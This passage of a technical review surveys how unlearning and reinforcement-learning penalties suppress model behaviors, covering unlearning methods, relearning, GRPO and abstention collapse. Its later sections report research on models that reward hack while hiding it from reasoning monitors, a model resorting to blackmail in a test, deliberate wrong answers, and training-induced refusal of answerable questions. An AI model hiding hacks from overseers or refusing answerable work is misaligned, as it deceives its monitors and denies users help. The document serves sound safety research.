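A more selective method might do better. The pruning procedure protected weights that mattered for ordinary factual questions and general instructions, but its protected examples included no justified corrections. Ma and colleagues instead adjusted the steering directions for yielding and updating so that neither had a component along the other. On one dataset, 10 of 36 settings then improved both kinds of correction without increasing yielding, up from 5. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the behaviors properly will take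 targeted training.

### Paris, Rome and selective updates

Unlearning a fact can weaken related facts in the same way. In research on the unlearning method MUDMAN, a model trained to forget that the capital of France is Paris also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. The effect was generally somewhat stronger for countries closer to France. It hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, and it did not make the false statement that Italy's capital is Paris any less likely. The researchers suspect that the training mostly disrupted the model's understanding of the English word "capital" in that context.

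Switching to a saturating loss would not by itself change the 75%. On a single unwanted token with probability *p*, unlikelihood training and CE-U multiply all of GA's slopes by the same number, *p*/(1 − *p*), and negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies them all by its weight. So from a given starting point, all four losses push the network's weights in the same direction and differ only in step size. With plain gradient descent and small steps, Rome falls in the same proportion to Paris under all four.

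Saturation still limits the total damage. Cutting the probability of "Paris" to 1% of its starting value lowers its log-probability by 4.6 nats. If the 75% ratio held throughout, "Rome" would lose about 3.5 nats and fall to 3% of its starting value. If GA continued until "Paris" had lost 20 nats, "Rome" would lose 15 and fall to about three ten-millionths of its starting value. Stopping at 4.6 nats is far better, but by then the model has already lost most of its tendency to answer "Rome".

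The usual remedy is a retain term, which is meant to repair such damage through further training. MUDMAN instead proposes preventing the damage, on the grounds that training is unlikely to find and restore everything it has disturbed. Its technique, disruption masking, computes one gradient for unlearning and another for the retain examples. It changes a weight only if the two gradients have the same sign for that weight.

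Suppose the unlearning gradient for two weights is (3, 2) and the retain gradient is (1, −4). With a small step of size η, the ordinary update lowers the unlearning loss by η(3 × 3 + 2 × 2) = 13η but raises the retain loss by η(2 × 4 − 3 × 1) = 5η. If masking leaves the second weight unchanged, the same step lowers the unlearning loss by 9η, about 70% as much, and lowers the retain loss by 3η.

The developers found that selective methods like this could unlearn much more aggressively for the same amount of disruption. Their comparison favored fast methods, and they concede that ordinary unlearning would do less damage at a smaller learning rate, though it would take much longer. A later version also removes irrelevant parts of the activations before computing the gradient. Without any retain training, it lowered accuracy on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, from 40% to 28%, with a tiny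 increase in loss on ordinary web text. An early trial on a tendency to make threats also looked promising, although the developers expect tendencies to be harder than facts to separate from general abilities.

Disruption masking depends on the retain examples as much as a retain term does. If none of them involves capital cities, the retain gradient may not show that an update will damage the model's recall of "Rome". The retain data also didn't include Geoffrey Hinton, which may explain why Ji and colleagues' model forgot him along with Isaac Newton.

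### What contrasting examples add

A contrasting example resembles the unwanted case but calls for the opposite response. It might be a harmless question about killing a computer process, a justified correction from a user, or a question about the capital of Italy. Random retain data can preserve general fluency without teaching the model which similar cases the suppression should not cover.

In the constructed refusal example, suppose the training data also include harmless requests with the alarming word, paired with normal answers. The word no longer predicts whether to refuse, so the model has to rely on harm. With a weight of 10.9 on harm and 0 on the word, the model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and only 1.8% of harmless ones, as before. It also refuses 99.9% of harmful requests that lack the alarming word, up from 81% without the contrasting examples.

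Contrasting examples work especially well with a saturating loss. If the model refuses the harmless look-alike 81% of the time, ordinary prediction loss on the correct answer pushes against refusal with a strength of 0.81. By then the push toward refusal from the harmful examples has fallen to 0.001, so almost nothing opposes the correction. With a non-saturating loss, that push would stay near full strength, and the contrasting examples would have to counter it for as long as training continued, unless the model learned to separate the two cases.

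*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) builds this contrast into reinforcement learning. On harmless prompts, it averages a reward for helpfulness with one for not refusing. A penalty for wrong answers may need a similar counterbalancing reward, because a model can avoid the penalty by declining questions it could have answered correctly.

Tests also need contrasting examples. Al Hasan and Biswas describe how XSTest matches its safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, so a model cannot do well on both by refusing everything or answering everything. A sycophancy test needs to include justified corrections for the same reason. For style, Paech and colleagues' check that a model could still use a banned phrase on request serves the same purpose.

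The effectiveness of training on contrasting examples depends on which differences the examples cover and whether the model can represent those differences separately. Models with low refusal rates on XSTest have had higher rates on FalseReject, and Llama-3.2-3B made fewer corrections after training even when its training data included hundreds of them.

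## Penalties in reinforcement learning

Developers choose retain examples and contrasting examples before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so the data change as the model changes. Once the model rarely gives a bad answer, it rarely receives a penalty.

Suppose a grader applies a penalty of *c* whenever the model answers "historical fiction", and gives every other answer a reward of zero. If the answer is a single token with probability *p*, the average reward is −*cp*. The slope of *p* with respect to the answer's logit is *p*(1 − *p*), so the average push is

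*c* · *p*(1 − *p*).

Each penalized sample pushes with strength *c*(1 − *p*), the same as gradient ascent (GA) with a weight of *c*. The model produces such a sample with probability *p*, so the average push is *cp*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 1, this is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 for GA on a forget set. The penalty is therefore a saturating loss on average, although each of its updates is a GA step.

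### Normalized and replayed penalties

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, weakens this self-limitation. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With the penalty above, the standard deviation in a large group is *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the average push by this number leaves

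√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.01 this is 0.0995, about ten times the 0.0099 of an ordinary penalty of 1. The size of the penalty also cancels out, so doubling it has no effect if nothing else makes the rewards in a group differ.

The tenfold increase requires groups of several hundred answers. When *p* is 0.01, most smaller groups contain no bad answer, and a group with identical rewards produces no push. The average push at that *p* is 0.067 for groups of 64 and 0.026 for groups of 8. Once *p* is well below 1/*G*, where *G* is the group size, the average push is about *p*√(*G* − 1). It again falls in proportion to *p*, so GRPO still saturates, but from a higher level.

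*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives both rules and checks them on a small decision layer attached to a frozen language model. When *p* was above 1/*G*, the push scaled as *p*^0.507 with normalization and *p*^0.951 without it, close to the predicted exponents of 0.5 and 1.

The two-token toy model shows what the square root does over time. The step counts are approximate, and the last column assumes very large groups.

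| Fall in the unwanted token's probability | GA | Penalty of 1 | Normalized penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.5 | 510 | 540 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.01 | 28 | 540 | 100 |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 23 | 49,500 | 900 |

Replaying old samples removes the self-limitation. If developers store bad answers and keep penalizing them however rare they have become, the push on each answer is *c*(1 − *p*), which does not shrink as *p* falls. This is equivalent to gradient ascent (GA) on a forget set made up of the model's own answers.

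Two standard corrections prevent this. The first multiplies each stored sample's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, which restores a factor of *p*. The second is the clipping used in proximal policy optimization (PPO). With a typical limit of 20%, a penalized sample stops contributing once its probability has fallen 20% below its original value. Most reinforcement learning reuses samples at least briefly, so these corrections matter even when bad answers are not stored permanently.

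### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. This gives the training a finite target, as the comparison with identity preference optimization (IPO) suggested.

Let *v* be the log-odds of the behavior, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *v*₀ its starting value. For a choice between two outcomes, KL(new‖starting) has slope *p*(1 − *p*)(*v* − *v*₀) with respect to *v*. If *b* is the weight on the KL penalty, the total downward push is

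*p*(1 − *p*) · [*c* + *b*(*v* − *v*₀)].

This is zero when *v* = *v*₀ − *c*/*b*, so at the optimum the odds of the behavior are multiplied by exp(−*c*/*b*). For example, if a model shows a behavior 20% of the time and *c*/*b* is 4, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0046, a rate of about 0.5%.

UNDIAL reaches the same target by subtracting γ = 4 from the unwanted token's logit. It has the same limitation, since a behavior that starts at 99% would still occur 64% of the time. UNDIAL's push toward the target depends only on the distance between the current and target probabilities. But in reinforcement learning, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies both the penalty and the KL pull, so a probability that has fallen far below the target returns very slowly. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, a behavior that has dropped to 0.01% gets an upward push of about 0.0001, compared with 0.0045 under UNDIAL.

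GRPO can also change the behavior's final rate. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so normalization rescales the reward but not the KL term. For a rare behavior, the effective penalty is then √(*G* − 1), or about 2.6 in groups of *G* = 8, whatever penalty the developers chose. In the 20% example with *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the final rate would be about 0.0006%, several hundred times lower than the 0.5% a developer would expect from *c*/*b*.

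### Training only on wrong answers

GA on a forget set can ruin a model, but Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning with only penalties did not ruin theirs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, sampling eight answers to each. One version learned only from its wrong answers, and another only from its right ones. The table shows results on the test problems.

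| Training | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| GRPO, both kinds | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO, both kinds | 76.6% | 96.3% |

The model trained only on penalties improved almost as much on single tries as the models that also received rewards, and its answers stayed varied. Rewarding right answers concentrated probability on a few solutions and made the model less likely to find at least one right answer in 256 tries. When Zhu and colleagues combined penalties with rewards but gave the rewards only a tenth of the weight, the model scored 76.6% on single tries and 96.7% with 256 tries.

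They attribute this partly to the push described above. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, it stops receiving updates from it. When the model is nearly certain of a token, such as a common word that also appears in wrong answers, the factor 1 − *p* keeps the update small. Probability taken from a wrong token goes to the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them.

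This last property helps only when the right answer is already likely, as it often is for a model that solves 63% of problems on its first try. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version that replayed stored mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the stability came from self-limitation.

The push against a rare bad answer is small on average but uneven. It is almost zero at most training steps, and nearly a full GA update when the model samples the answer. GRPO enlarges that update, because a single bad answer in a group of 64 has a normalized reward of about −7.9, compared with −1 for an ordinary penalty of 1.

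Such updates can also affect good answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes a mild effect, related to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of correct answers falls or barely rises during GRPO training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies the same effect in models that use search tools. Its theorem shows that the effect is worse when the model assigns low probability to the wrong answers and when their internal representations resemble those of the right answers. The first condition becomes more common as training suppresses the wrong answers.

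### Searching for rare failures

Self-limitation protects the model but leaves rare failures in place. A chatbot that answers billions of questions will still produce a one-in-a-million failure thousands of times. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) proposes RePULSe, a method that looks for such failures during training.

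RePULSe trains a second language model to produce bad answers that the main model might also give. The second model's target is the main model's distribution, reweighted toward answers with low rewards. The main model is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, plus GA on the bad answers that the second model finds.

Whether the combined loss saturates depends on how the developers reweight the distribution. Suppose the reweighting makes a bad answer *K* times as likely relative to a good one, and the second model matches its target perfectly. Bad answers then make up a share

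*s* = *Kp* / (*Kp* + 1 − *p*)

of the samples. GA on those samples pushes against the bad answer with strength *s* − *p*, because it also pushes against the good answers that the search returns. With *K* = 1,000, the push is about 0.5 when *p* is one in a thousand, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary penalty of 1. When *p* is one in a million, the push has fallen to 0.001. So this version saturates too, but only at much lower probabilities.

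Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only answers with rewards below a threshold. With this version, *s* is always 1 and the push is 1 − *p*, the same as for GA, so the loss never saturates. They used the first version in their experiments because the threshold version did worse in limited tests. They suspect that the threshold version gave the second model too little guidance, and that the second model learned nothing when no sample fell below the threshold.

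The first test of RePULSe used a very small model that completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the exact probability of offensive words could be calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly but then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it and achieved nearly the same average reward.

They then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. At low rates of bad answers, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between those rates and the average reward, which included a KL penalty. It used half as many updates to the main model, because the search used the other half of the samples. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack with prompts optimized to produce bad answers, though this test used only ten prompts.

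RePULSe's advantage depends on the main model having nearly finished its ordinary training. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, ordinary methods that made twice as many passes over the data did much better than RePULSe. The search also becomes harder as the main model improves, because a model that starts with very few bad answers gives the second model little to learn from. The second model is also a risk, because a capable version would be trained to produce harmful text and someone could steal or misuse it.

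*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. It trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible steps, because models learn more from near misses than from obvious errors, as Hamdan and Yuret found.

### The abstention trap

Saturation can also preserve a mistake. Che and colleagues studied a common proposal for reducing false answers, in which a model scores 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for saying it doesn't know. If *q* is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is (1 + λ)*q* − λ, so the best policy is to answer when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ), or about 82% for λ = 4.5.

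A model trained by gradient steps can learn to answer no questions, even when answering some would earn points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5 points, and declining to answer scores 0. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points per question on the first half and loses an average of 3.4 on the second, for an overall average loss of about 1.5. The model should answer only the first half. But if all questions share a general tendency to answer, the larger losses on the second half reduce that tendency for every question.

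Let *p* now be the probability of answering and *m* the average score for doing so. The push toward answering is

*p*(1 − *p*) · [*m* − *b*(*v* − *v*₀)],

which is the earlier KL formula with *m* in place of −*c*. As *p* approaches zero, the score stops teaching the model which questions it could answer, because it no longer tries any. The KL pull toward the starting model fades by the same factor. When the probability of answering is 0.00002, the reward for answering a question the model knows gives a push of only 0.000009.

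The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, a model that refuses every question has a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats. With *b* = 0.05, the upper end of the range Che and colleagues call typical, the penalty is 0.1 points, while refusing everything avoids an average loss of 1.3 points. Reversing the divergence to KL(starting‖new) would prevent a complete collapse, because it grows without limit as the new model's probability of answering approaches zero.

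The theory requires that answering every question loses points on average, that the model sometimes chooses to abstain during training, and that the questions share a decision mechanism whose confidence signal stays within fixed limits. If each question had its own adjustable logit, the model would learn to answer the ones it knew. The first condition may be common on hard questions. On a 2025 benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, at least 33 of roughly 36 leading models scored below zero.

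The training curve can also mislead developers. As the model stops answering, its average score rises from negative toward zero, which looks like steady improvement.

Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could directly measure the probability of answering. They tracked 500 held-out questions from a group on which the model was highly accurate. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time.

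A control experiment removed the reward signal for the questions that the model usually got wrong and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in every run, which shows that penalties on the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient had length 0 and the KL penalty gradient had length below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had length 108 at the same step.

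A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps but later recovered in a single run. The probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then rose between steps 6,300 and 7,900 to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. If training had stopped before the recovery, the model would have refused nearly everything.

GRPO changes the effective scoring rule by normalizing rewards within each group. When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one, and that answer's normalized reward is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong. The model therefore learns as if λ were 1, whatever penalty was chosen. With an intended λ of 4.5, GRPO then reinforces rare answers on questions where the model has a 50–82% chance of being right, although the intended rule discourages them. When answers are more common, the intended penalty takes effect again. The two effects balance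 at an answer rate of about 1/*G*, so on these questions the group size determines how often the model answers.

Contrasting examples don't help in reinforcement learning the same way they do in fine-tuning, where the training data supply the correct reply. The contrasting examples here are questions whose answers the model knows, but they can push the model toward answering only if it samples an answer.

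Che and colleagues therefore recommend requiring the model to answer every question during training and state its confidence. The model earns points for correct answers and for accurate confidence, and developers apply a confidence threshold only after training. Correctness needs to earn more points than accurate confidence. Otherwise the model can gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose and accurately reporting that it will.

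On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe. They didn't test whether the model could state its confidence in words, nor did they test refusals in free-form text. They built the training mixtures so that answering every question would lose points. Two earlier projects with λ = 1 reduced false answers without runaway refusal, possibly because answering every question would not have lost points on their training data.

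### Training on written reasoning

A penalty can also suppress evidence of a behavior instead of the behavior itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it got a high score without doing the task as intended.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

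If the last two measures refer to the same hacks, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number that the model mentioned fell by about 10%. The 61% drop is in the frequency of certain terms, so it greatly overstates the fall in mentioned hacks.

The KL formula shows how this could happen. Suppose training penalizes any shortcut that the reasoning mentions. Open and silent shortcuts earn the same task reward, but only the open ones get the penalty. At the optimum, the ratio of silent to open shortcuts therefore grows by a factor of exp(*c*/*b*), whatever the task reward is. A *c*/*b* of about 1.5 would raise the silent share from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is only an illustration, since the run may not have used a KL penalty or reached its optimum.

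In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't give the rate of hacking in the comparison run, so the 26% rise in hacking may have had another cause, such as the task reward. The affected run was also small and not part of any production model.

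A saturating penalty doesn't prevent a model from replacing open shortcuts with silent ones. The penalty on open shortcuts fades as they become rare, but the task reward still favors silent ones. Unlike the model in the abstention trap, a model that makes this switch loses no task reward by avoiding the penalty, and anyone who monitors only its reasoning would think it had improved.

### OpenAI's goblins

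Sometimes developers can remove the cause of a behavior instead of penalizing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" became 52% more common.

The habit appeared mostly in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems that contained neither word.

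A reward on the model's own samples has the same factor *p*(1 − *p*) as a penalty, but its push grows over time because the model samples the rewarded word more often as it becomes more common. The push peaks when the word appears half the time. In the toy model, a reward of 1 would need 49,500 steps to raise a word from 0.01% to 1%, then 540 more to reach 50%. A verbal habit can therefore be almost unnoticeable for most of the time that training reinforces it.

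OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. But as the creature words became more common in those replies, they became more common in other replies by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Some of that data came from earlier models, so text showing one model's habit could be used to train the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find such causes earlier.

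OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Adding a penalty would have left the original reward in place and conflicted with it. The penalty could also have made the model avoid goblins when a user asked for them in a fantasy story. But removing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

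OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the change, and filtering may not be enough. Engels and Nanda found that removing examples of a trait from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the trait (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026). They studied Gemini models that were confused about the date or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts and their replies left both traits in place, but replacing the replies with ones from a different model removed them. The traits apparently spread through replies that didn't obviously show them. A word like "goblin" is easier to find than a disposition to blackmail, but a filter for creature words would still keep every other reply from the models that had the habit.

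## Whether the suppressed behavior can be restored

A habit can persist after the reward that caused it is gone, as GPT-5.5's goblins did, and even after training meant to suppress it. A model that has stopped giving an answer may start again after fine-tuning on a few related examples, an effect researchers call relearning. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further.

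The strongest argument for a non-saturating objective is that it makes the suppressed behavior harder to relearn. Suppose a suppression loss has lowered the probability of "historical" to 5%, while "literary" has 50%. A model that always outputs its most likely word no longer outputs "historical", but raising that word's logit by 2.3 relative to "literary" would make the two equally likely. If training had continued until "historical" had a probability of one in a million, with "literary" still at 50%, the logit would have to rise by 13.

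### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues develop this argument using an answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor. The margin is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice, and it is −2.3 in the example above. Many words in an answer are easy to predict without knowing the facts, so Yin and colleagues measure the margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, then average these values over the forget set.

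The researchers applied fourteen unlearning methods to Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using the 10% forget set of TOFU. At the smallest size, the reference model, which was never trained on the forget set, had an average margin of −4.01, meaning the correct token was roughly 1/55 as likely as its strongest competitor. The unlearned models ended with margins between −2.33 (about a tenth as likely) and −0.14 (almost as likely). Across the three sizes, 41 of 42 unlearned models ended with a margin above the reference's, a pattern the researchers call the margin cliff. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model trained with gradient ascent (GA) and a retain term, whose written answers about real authors and general facts had almost no overlap with the correct ones.

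They then retrained each model on 20 of the 400 forgotten question-and-answer pairs and measured how much its answers to other forgotten questions overlapped with the correct ones (ROUGE-L). The 1-billion-parameter models averaged 0.41. Seven variants of negative preference optimization (NPO) with added defenses also averaged 0.41, compared with 0.35 for plain NPO. In one example, a model trained with GA and a retain term gave a wrong name for a forgotten author before retraining and the right name afterward.

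### How the forget and retain terms balance

Training settles where the gradients of the forget and retain terms cancel. The two terms conflict partly because their datasets share wording. About 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set, so suppressing an answer from the forget set can disturb the retained answers.

Suppose the retain term pushes up the logit of "historical" with a constant strength of 0.05. Unlikelihood training pushes it down with a strength equal to the word's probability, *p*, so the two balance when *p* is 5%. At the same probability, GA pushes down with strength 0.95, so *p* keeps falling unless the retain term's push grows to nearly 1. Because unlikelihood training's push weakens as *p* falls, it could leave the answer more likely than it is in the reference.

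Yin and colleagues prove that the cliff follows if the retain term keeps the average log-odds of the forgotten tokens above a certain floor. If a forgotten token has probability *p*, its strongest competitor has probability at most 1 − *p*, so the token's margin is at least its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the average log-odds are higher than the reference's margin, the model's margin must be too. The assumption is already close to the conclusion, but the researchers confirmed directly that the log-odds were high enough in 34 of the 42 models.

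The proof does not require a saturating loss. Saturation gives a reason to expect the floor, but four of the fourteen methods have a push that does not vanish at probability zero, and for those the researchers assume the floor. At the smallest size, the margins for these four were −2.33 (GA with a retain term), −1.22 (RMU), −0.14 (UNDIAL) and −1.12 (PDU). These span the whole range of the fourteen, so saturation can't be the whole cause of the cliff.

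The margin gives some indication of how much retraining restores. In the published figures for the fourteen smallest models, the final margin and the overlap after retraining have a correlation of about 0.64. But five of these models come from NPO and close variants with nearly identical results. GA with a retain term, which had the lowest margin of all, recovered to an overlap of 0.43, more than NPO did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also finds that models with nearly the same accuracy on forgotten material can differ in how much relearning restores, so there are other ways to make forgetting last besides suppressing the output further.

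### A hinge on the margin

To push the models past the cliff, Yin and colleagues add a loss called a margin hinge. If *m* is the current margin of a token and *m*₀ is its margin in the never-trained reference, the loss is

(1/κ) · log(1 + *e*^(κ(*m* − *m*₀)))

averaged over the tokens of the answer, with κ = 5. The margin is the difference between two logits, so the push on the correct token's logit, before averaging, is

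1/(1 + *e*^(−κ(*m* − *m*₀))).

This is 0.993 when the margin is one nat above the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.007 one nat below it. The push therefore stays near full strength while the token's margin is well above the reference, even if the token is already rare.

The hinge is better described as target-anchored than as non-saturating, Yin and colleagues' term, because its gradient fades once the margin falls below the reference's. It also meets their formal definition of a saturating loss, since a token's margin falls without limit as its probability goes to zero. In practice, the hinge differs from NPO in where its gradient fades.

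Models that had already gone through unlearning received 80 more training steps with the hinge alongside the original losses, while a KL penalty limited changes in answers to ordinary instructions. At the smallest size, the average overlap after relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and all fourteen methods improved. Retraining that directly targeted the margin was no better at restoring the behavior than ordinary retraining.

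As a side effect, average model utility on TOFU fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11. The paper's main table shows a larger drop, from 0.44 to 0.11, because it takes the earlier scores from TOFU's official evaluation software and the later ones from the researchers' own software, which gives the same original models 0.27 rather than 0.44.

General academic knowledge, as measured by MMLU, held up better in larger models. At 1 billion parameters, three of the fourteen models fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. At 3 billion, eleven stayed within 2 percentage points of their earlier scores, and at 8 billion, eleven stayed within 3. The worst exception was JensUn, which fell from 67% to 24% at 8 billion.

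MMLU may understate the damage, though. *Unlearning That Lasts* points out that the test only compares the probabilities of fixed options, so a model can do well on it after losing the ability to write fluently. TOFU utility still fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 in the 3-billion-parameter models. In one example, a model of the smallest size trained with the hinge answered a question about a forgotten author with a string of question marks and apostrophes.

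### Overshooting the reference

The hinge was meant to lower the margin to the reference's level, but the smallest models ended an average of 31 nats below it. The hinge's gradient is almost zero that far down, so the original losses, which were still active, probably pushed many of the models further below the reference. When Yin and colleagues removed GA's own forgetting term during the extra training, the overlap after relearning rose from 0.16 to 0.30. This is the study's most direct evidence that continuing to train a model to forget makes the forgetting last, but the model's utility was poor with or without that term.

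The overshoot also made forgotten data recognizable in a new way. Membership tests predict whether a text was in a model's training data, often from the probability the model assigns to it. They are usually scored by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Before the hinge, a test based on prediction loss had an average AUC of 0.85. Afterward the average was 0.17. Reversing the test's verdicts would raise that to 0.83, so the low score does not show successful forgetting.

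Across five such tests, the average distance from 0.5 hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32, and it improved for only six of the fourteen methods. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, the distance rose from 0.03 to 0.23, so the hinge created a signal where there had been almost none. The forgotten texts stood out because the model assigned them unusually low probability. This is over-suppression and might be anti-behavior, although a model that answered every forgotten question with gibberish would produce the same signal.

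### Regained facts and regained fluency

Part of the recovery that Yin and colleagues measured may just be a return to writing ordinary answers. A fluent guess shares many words with the correct answer even if its facts are wrong. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that had never seen the forget set scored an overlap of 0.39 on it. For the same model and forget set, the figures from Yin and colleagues average about 0.38 after relearning without the hinge and 0.10 with it.

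The two papers may calculate overlap differently, but the comparison suggests that many of the retrained models were no closer to the forgotten answers than a never-trained reference would be. Some were certainly closer, since the highest score was 0.61. The hinge-trained models scored far below the reference. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the never-trained model's score as its target because a model could score near zero by answering everything with gibberish.

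The correct name that one model gave after retraining is also weaker evidence than it seems, because TOFU has 20 questions about each author and the retraining examples may have included another one that contained the name. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining on some forgotten facts and testing others that can't be guessed from them. When the models had learned the facts in pretraining, retraining restored 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. They also found signs that unlearning looks more durable than it is when the tested facts were learned in fine-tuning, as in TOFU.

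Two other results from Yin and colleagues count against saturation as the main explanation. On MUSE-News, eleven of thirteen models ended training with margins within 1.1 nats of the reference's, even though most of them used saturating losses. Relearning raised their average overlap only from 0.047 to 0.053. This fits the idea that the behavior is hard to restore in models near the reference, but it also shows that a saturating loss does not always leave a model's margin above the reference's.

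The second result comes from a version of the hinge for developers who have no never-trained reference, which uses the starting model's margins as the target instead. Unlearned models are mostly below those margins already, so the hinge contributes little to the training. Yet the average overlap after relearning was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary version. Much of the resistance must therefore come from the rest of the extra training, which includes the original losses and a new retain term. Continuing the original training for the same number of steps, without the hinge or the new retain term, would help show how much each part contributes.

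### A saturating loss that resisted relearning

*Unlearning That Lasts* proposes JensUn, which trains a model to replace the old answer with "No idea". The loss term that teaches this refusal starts out weak. When the refusal's first token has a probability of 1%, the term's absolute slopes over all logits add up to 0.046, compared with 1.98 for ordinary prediction loss. The retain term has zero slope at the start, so neither term changes the model much early in training.

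The researchers tested JensUn on 100 questions about little-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars, that a 3-billion-parameter model had learned about in pretraining. They counted a fact as remembered if the model correctly answered any of several versions of the question. Before unlearning, the model remembered 76% of the facts. After unlearning, they retrained the models either on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covers the same subjects but not the forgotten facts. The table shows the share of facts remembered.

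| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with a retain term | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence toward a refusal | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Whether a loss saturates doesn't predict which models relearn here. GA's push on the old answer doesn't fade, yet the model trained with it regained about half of the facts. The push does fade with both JensUn and the KL loss toward a refusal, but their results were very different. JensUn also did the least damage. After 400 steps of JensUn, the model's general replies beat the starting model's in 53% of comparisons, compared with 15% for the model trained with GA.

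Doubling the length of training made JensUn far more durable on the harder test. Yin and colleagues argue that longer training can't help because the forget and retain terms will already have balanced. Perhaps JensUn had not reached that balance after 200 steps, or perhaps the behavior became harder to restore without a visible change in the model's answers.

JensUn did much worse in Yin and colleagues' experiments, where its overlap rose to 0.45 after relearning at the smallest size. But that model had forgotten little before retraining. It scored 0.71 on a combined forgetting measure where lower is better, compared with 0.30 for NPO. In the paper that introduced JensUn, the model was also retrained on forgotten material. After 200 steps on questions from two of the five subjects, it recalled 5% of the facts about the other three, and after 1,000 steps it recalled 15%. These results are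 encouraging, but they come from the method's inventors, and the forget set is small.

### Irreversible forgetting and broken models

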